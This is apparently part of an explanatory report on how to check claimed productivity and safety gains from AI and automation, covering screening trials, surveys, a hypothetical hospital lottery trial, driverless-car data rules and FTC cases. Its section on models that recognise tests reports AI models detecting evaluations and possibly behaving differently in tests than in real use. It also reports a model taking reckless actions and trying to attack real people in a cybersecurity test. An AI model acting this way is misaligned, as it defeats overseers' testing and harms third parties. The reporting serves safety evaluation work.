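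Results were better in breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to that routine or to one in which AI rated the risk of each mammogram, with one radiologist reading most of them and two reading the riskiest. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that the AI group had 44% fewer readings and 29% more cancers found.

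The number of cancers found is an imperfect measure, because screening can detect tumours that would never have caused harm. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Lancet*, therefore also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings, many of which a scan had missed. They found 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Chance could explain the difference, but the trial was large enough to rule out an increase of more than 18%. Public bodies and a cancer charity paid for the trial. It tested one product in one country's screening programme, where experienced radiologists still read every scan.

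### Company and national figures

Ports are adopting AI before most can show what they gain from it. In a survey of 103 industry experts by the consultancy BCG and a terminal-industry standards group, 44% said their companies were scaling up AI applications or had reached more advanced stages (Bylett, 2026, *AI commercial returns questioned…*). Respondents most often named uncertain returns as an obstacle (41%), followed by data quality (32%) and connecting the systems (30%). Only 18% reported a better experience for customers. These are opinions, like those in McKinsey's 2017 survey. BCG sells advice on adopting AI, so it has little reason to exaggerate the doubts.

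Chinese ports report much firmer gains. The government says that an AI logistics platform at Ningbo-Zhoushan has cut customers' cargo preparation time by 50%, order processing time by 66% and average transport costs by 6.7%. Even if all three figures are right, transport costs fell only about a tenth as much as order processing time in percentage terms.

Executives in other industries mostly report no effect on productivity so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% said it had not affected their productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) matched surveys of 25,000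 Danish workers to official payroll records. Chatbot users estimated they saved about 3% of their working time, but the records showed almost no effect on their pay or hours. Both studies cover a period when few firms had the agents that Microsoft's engineers now use.

National figures are too coarse to show whether AI tools deliver the promised gains. BLS reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1% in a year, at the low end of its range for the past two years. If a twentieth of all paid work became 26% more productive, as in the Copilot trials, output per hour across the economy would rise by about 1%, or about a third of a percentage point a year over three years. Ordinary swings in the economy are larger than that, so steady national growth doesn't contradict the company studies.

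### Models that recognise a test

Developers also claim that their AI models are safe, based largely on tests before release. Anthropic's report on its model Mythos 5 says that the model "shows more aligned behavior than models from other developers", where "aligned" means acting as its developers and users intend. Anthropic ran the tests and chose the comparison, so this is a vendor claim. The report also discloses that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that it is often aware of being evaluated and doesn't always mention this in its written reasoning.

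Outside testers have found the same awareness in a later version. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, from other companies, can also tell when someone is evaluating them.

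A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without concluding that it is or behaving differently. But if its behaviour does change, the test no longer measures what happens in use. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't, and that it suspects a test in 96% of test runs but only 10% of real ones. Testers will see harm in 1.2% of runs, while users will see it in 4.6%. If the two harm rates are swapped, testers will see 4.8% and users 1.4%.

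Testers could look only at the runs that show no sign of suspicion, but 1,000 runs would include only about 40 of these. By the rule used for driverless cars, 40 runs with no harmful act rule out only a rate above 7.5%, whereas 1,000 would rule out anything above 0.3%. The 40 also aren't a random sample, since they may be the runs with the simplest tasks, and in some the model may have been suspicious without writing it down.

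Experiments show that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, but results differ on whether it behaves better or worse. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, said in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested increased its covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. That would make models look safer in tests than they are.

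OpenAI's researchers found the reverse in their own models, all six of which did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). In both settings, an agent met a warning or a restriction and had to decide what to do. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose shifted the results substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose shifted them substantially in the other. The gaps between tests and real use were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

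The two findings are compatible if a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks is being tested. A model that thinks the test is about honesty may behave better than usual, while one that thinks the test is about finishing the job may ignore a warning. Testers who don't know what the model assumed can't tell whether their result is too high or too low, so they can't correct it by a fixed amount. Hsu and Arnesen could measure the gap only because OpenAI holds records of real use. An outside body such as AISI has no such records unless a developer shares them, just as nobody can calculate Cruise's crash rate without its mileage.

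During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software that they might install. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model mentions a simulation in its reasoning, because a model that wrongly decides it is in a test can do the same thing in real use.

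## Ways to check a claimed gain

To avoid most of the errors described so far, a buyer has to act before the new system is in use. In a hypothetical example, a chain of twelve hospitals is considering AI software that listens to outpatient consultations and drafts the doctors' notes. The vendor says it cuts the time doctors spend on notes by 40%. Each hospital spends $10 million a year on wages in its outpatient clinics and would pay $100,000 a year for the software.

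### Before the software arrives

Lin and colleagues argue that evaluators too often start from whatever data they have, when they should start from the claim and the decision that depends on it. The chain has to decide whether to equip all twelve hospitals, and the 40% cut in time spent on notes isn't enough to decide that. If doctors work 30% of the paid hours and spend a quarter of their time on notes, a 40% cut frees 3% of the clinics' paid hours (0.30 × 0.25 × 0.40). Even if doctors spend all of that time on extra patients, patients per paid hour rise by only 3.1%. That would be worth about $300,000 a year to each hospital, and the software pays for itself at a gain of 1%.

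Before seeing any results, the chain writes down one main measure, patients seen per 100 paid hours, counting the hours of clerks who correct the notes and technicians who support the software. It also writes down the 1% gain it needs and the benchmark, which is the hospitals still waiting for the software in the same months. This takes a few days of meetings, but it prevents anyone from picking the measure after seeing the results. If the software did nothing and managers looked at ten unrelated measures, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test is about 40%. Choosing early also gives the chain time to fix gaps in the measure. Paid hours would miss any time saved by doctors who write notes at home in the evening, unpaid, so the chain adds a second measure for evening work.

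The next step is to set a baseline. Payroll and appointment records already cover a full year, which includes the winter rush and avoids starting from an unusually bad quarter. Suppose patients per 100 paid hours typically differ by 12% between hospitals because they treat different illnesses. If the chain compared six hospitals with six others on that figure alone, chance could move the result by about 15 percentage points either way, enough to hide a 3% gain. Comparing each hospital with its own previous year removes most of that variation. No existing record counts mistakes in the notes, so the chain has to pay doctors to check a sample before the software arrives. Lin and colleagues warn that evidence nobody collected at the start may be impossible to recover later.

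### The lottery and the count

The chain draws six hospitals by lottery to get the software in January. The other six get it a year later. The draw stops managers and the vendor from starting with the best-run clinics. A year later the changes in patients per 100 paid hours are:

| Group | Each hospital's change | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Software from January | +7%, +5%, +5%, +4%, +2%, +1% | +4% |
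| Still waiting | +3%, +2%, +2%, +1%, 0%, −2% | +1% |

The software's measured gain is 3 percentage points, close to what the vendor's claim implied. The vendor could truthfully advertise 7% by citing the best hospital, or 4% by comparing results with the year before.

The lottery also allows a simple test of whether the gain was due to chance. There are 924 ways to draw six hospitals from twelve. If the software did nothing, each hospital would have changed by the same amount whichever group it was in, and only 36 of the 924 draws (3.9%) would produce a gap of 3 points or more in either direction. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the usual 95% range for the gain runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points, and the software must gain the chain 1 point to pay for itself, so the evidence that it pays for itself is weaker than the evidence that it helps.

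Counting patients doesn't show whether the notes are right. Suppose doctors who don't know which hospital a note came from read 1,000 notes from each group and find 14 serious errors in the software group and 10 in the other. The ratio is 1.4, with a range from 0.6 to 3.2, so the software could have cut errors by more than a third or tripled them. With 10,000 notes from each group and the same error rates, the range would narrow to between 1.1 and 1.8, and the harm would be clear. At five minutes a note, the larger check takes about 1,670 hours of reading and the smaller one about 170. Many buyers would skip the larger check, and the harm would go undetected.

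Someone other than the chain and the vendor should hold the records. A university team could receive the payroll and appointment data every month, directly from the hospitals' systems, so that nobody could redefine the categories later, as Tesla did with its Autopilot reports. The vendor would supply only a log of which version of the software ran when. This would take some weeks of an analyst's time and require a legal agreement to protect patients. Lin and colleagues would still involve operators, but they recommend outside audits or repeat studies and ask operators to disclose how they collected and defined the data.

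Finally, the chain announces the trial publicly before January and publishes all twelve results. This may embarrass the hospital that lost 2%, and rivals will learn a little. But if the chain published only its successes, the next buyer would see only gains of 7%, 5% and 5%. In psychiatric drug trials, selective publication accounts for most of the advantage that drugs had in their makers' own studies.

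### The RAVE checklist outside driving

The RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist is the most detailed published procedure for this kind of comparison. Researchers, insurers and companies that build self-driving vehicles began it at a meeting in Washington in January 2024, and the vehicle companies employed seven of its fifteen authors. Scanlon and colleagues group its fifteen recommendations under quality, transparency and interpretation, and divide them into 43 items. They label 27 "required", which researchers should follow where they apply and the data allow, and the other 16 "recommended".

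Several checklist items cover mistakes that are easy to miss. For example, researchers might treat towing as a sign of a serious crash, but operators often have a driverless car towed after a light bump because it has damaged a sensor, while a person would have driven home. When the right method is unclear, the checklist recommends choosing the one that makes the automated system look worse, or calculating how much the choice matters. It also warns against assuming that deadly crashes fall as much as minor ones, because they have different causes.

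The hospitals also need matching units, a stated margin of error, and a description of where the system ran and whether a person supervised it. The warning about severity also applies, since fewer spelling mistakes in the notes would be weak evidence of fewer wrong drug doses.

Other parts of the checklist don't transfer as well. It relies on an existing human benchmark, such as the crash counts that police and highway agencies keep. No such public record exists for crane moves or warehouse picks, and GAO could not find data on the effects of port automation. The checklist also covers only cars that drive with nobody at the wheel. Scanlon and colleagues say that there are further difficulties, which they don't address, when a human can take over and uses the automation only some of the time. Most AI tools now in offices and hospitals work this way, so a study of them resembles the Tesla figures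 more than Waymo's.

The checklist's largest gap is that it covers retrospective studies. It has no item on fixing the measure in advance, disclosing who paid, or having an outsider hold the data. Adjusting for differences in exposure is only "recommended", even though the mix of roads explained part of Tesla's lead with Full Self-Driving.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, argue that driverless cars are harder to evaluate than earlier safety technology, partly because the system controls the whole driving task. The hospitals' evaluation is easier because their lottery creates a comparison group for which the same data are recorded in the same way, so most of the checklist's steps for lining up two sets of data are unnecessary. Lin and colleagues offer a more general list, called an evaluation contract,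 which specifies what is measured, over what exposure, under which conditions, how the data came about and who can see them. They present it as a concept and say that its use in other fields needs further study.

### Who can demand the data

Few buyers will do all this voluntarily, and people who share the road with a robotaxi aren't buyers. The strongest public evidence in this field exists because a federal order requires companies to report their crashes, though not the miles they drive. In its 2026 *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, written to renew the order, NHTSA explains that the order is meant to find defects. Most of the 14 comments supported the renewal but asked for changes, and NHTSA decided to leave the order unchanged. An amendment in June 2025 had already narrowed which minor crashes companies must report, so a fall in reported crashes since then may reflect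 the new rules as well as better driving.

California has gone further. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules from April 28 that require companies to report miles driven, system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists August 26 as the start of monthly reporting and September 30 as the deadline for the first quarterly reports. Companies must also test a car for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they can apply to deploy it commercially. This is a modest test of safety. At the human crash rate in the cities that IIHS studied, an average driver would have about 0.2 police-reported crashes in 50,000 miles, and so would probably have none. The state also asks for a structured argument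 that the vehicle is safe.

Congress has two proposals for national mileage data. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act that would replace NHTSA's order with a national database. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that a House panel advanced the bill in February. Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the second proposal, the *AV Safety Data Act* (2025), in the House, and Senator Edward Markey's office (2026) announced a Senate version in January 2026.

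| Rule or bill | Status | Miles companies would report |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash order | In force | None |
| California's rules | In force since April 2026 | Monthly in testing, quarterly in commercial service |
| SELF DRIVE Act (draft) | Through a House panel | Quarterly totals, for at least five years |
| AV Safety Data Act | Introduced in both chambers | Monthly, by software version, road type, county and whether anyone was aboard |

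A quarterly mileage total would have let IIHS calculate crash rates for Cruise and Zoox, but not correct them for easy roads or empty cars. The AV Safety Data Act would make those corrections possible. It also covers driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's, but only the miles driven with the system on, so outsiders still wouldn't know how many miles people drive the same cars themselves. The SELF DRIVE Act would override state laws on automated vehicles, so it could end California's fuller reporting.

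Neither bill seems close to becoming law. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that a House committee voted 62 to 2 in May for a transport bill that includes a federal framework for automated trucks, but it was unclear whether Congress would act on automated vehicles more broadly. NHTSA also plans a rule on how to assess automated driving. According to the regulatory agenda of the White House budget office (OMB), no uniform approach exists, and a first request for comments is scheduled for October 2026.

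Public data on warehouse injuries include the hours worked at each site but not whether it uses robots. The data come from yearly summaries that OSHA requires from workplaces with at least 250 employees and from smaller ones in listed industries. If OSHA also asked whether and when each site began using robots, outsiders could compare injury rates in the same buildings before and after.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform for as long as they remain in use. High-risk systems include many medical devices and software that assigns work based on workers' behaviour. The companies must show their monitoring data to the authorities but need not publish them, so a hospital choosing between two alarms may not have access to the data for either. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start for the workplace systems and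 August 2027 for products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission's separate powers to evaluate general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began in August 2026.

### Proof behind an advertisement

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose advertising lacks evidence. Under its 1984 policy statement, an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The evidence required depends on the product, the harm a false claim would do and the cost of getting the evidence. An advertiser that says "tests prove" must have those tests. In 2012 the FTC settled with five sellers of replacement windows over "up to" claims, and barred them from advertising a maximum saving unless nearly all customers could expect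 to reach it. Few of the "up to" figures for warehouse robots would meet that standard.

The FTC applied the policy to AI in two cases. Evolv sold scanners to schools as an AI replacement for metal detectors. In its 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that the company had made unsupported claims about weapon detection, speed, false alarms and labour costs. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. Workado advertised a tool for spotting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's 2025 complaint, independent testing on general text found 53% accuracy, little better than chance. The company had used a model trained on academic writing, so the sample didn't match the tool's use.

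Neither settlement included a fine, and both came after customers had bought the product. The rule also doesn't require a company to publish its evidence. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News. The agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, so the inquiry seems to concern promises about safety more than promises about speed. If the inquiry extends to the companies' safety tests, the FTC will have to account for the fact that models can recognise when they are being tested.

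### Paying only for results

A buyer can also use the contract to make the vendor prove the gain. Builders have long sold energy-saving work this way, guaranteeing the savings and making up any shortfall. Kroger, by contrast, had to pay to leave its disappointing Ocado centres.

The value of payment by results as a check depends on who defines the result. Intercom launched its customer-service agent Fin in 2023 at 99 cents for each query it resolved. A query counted as resolved if the customer said so or left without asking for more help, so Intercom would also be paid when a customer gave up in frustration.

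Chance also affects payments tied to measured savings. Suppose the hospital chain pays the vendor half of the measured saving instead of a licence fee. With a true gain of 3%, the vendor would receive about $150,000 per hospital. If the software did nothing, there would still be a measured gain about half the time by chance. The vendor would collect about $23,000 per hospital on average, because the chain pays for lucky results and the vendor owes nothing for unlucky ones. Carrying losses forward to later years would fix most of that. The contract also needs a benchmark, which is no longer available once all twelve hospitals have the software.

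### Secrecy, cost, changing software and delay

Companies object that outside checks expose trade secrets. That is a fair objection for some technical details, as Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* accepts. But the federal order also lets companies ask to withhold the software version, whether the car was within its operating limits, and the description of the crash, which are among the facts researchers need most. The case for keeping mileage secret is weaker, since Waymo publishes its own and, according to an article reproduced by Rep. Kevin Mullin's office (2025), has supported federal collection of it. The hospitals could publish percentage changes without revealing how many patients they see, and an auditor could check the unpublished figures in confidence.

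Checking a claimed gain is often less of a burden than it sounds. NHTSA estimates that its crash order takes 110 companies 19,208 hours a year, or about 175 hours each, and it allows two hours for a crash report. If a monthly mileage report also took two hours, it would add about 14%. For the hospitals, 170 hours of checking notes and some weeks of analysis cost little compared with $1.2 million a year in licences. The objection that checking is too burdensome is much stronger for a small buyer. A firm with one warehouse can't randomly choose which sites get the software, though it can often switch the software on and off by shift. A port that rebuilds a terminal once in thirty years can't do either, and has to rely on comparing good records from before and after the rebuild with its neighbours' records.

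Software may also change before a study of it is finished. Newer models were already on sale when METR published its trial of AI coding tools in 2025. Evaluators can record the software version with every result, as the AV Safety Data Act would require for miles driven. They can also repeat the comparison as the software changes. If the hospitals randomly chose one clinic day in ten to work without the software, they would have a new estimate every few months. They would have to start early, because METR found that people who are used to a tool may refuse to work without it.

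The most serious objection is that it is harmful to make anyone wait for something that works. If the software's gain really is 3%, six hospitals that wait a year each lose about $200,000 after the licence fee, or $1.2 million in all. If it does nothing, waiting saves them $600,000 in that year and saves the chain $1.2 million in every later year. Most rollouts take months anyway. A lottery that only decides the order need not slow them down, and reporting miles causes no delay.

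If a system prevents deaths, finishing the trial may not justify withholding it from half the hospitals. Before the trial starts, the chain can set a result that would end it early, strict enough that a lucky first quarter won't meet it. If the first six hospitals reach that result, the other six should get the system at once, even though the chain would then learn less about its long-term effects.
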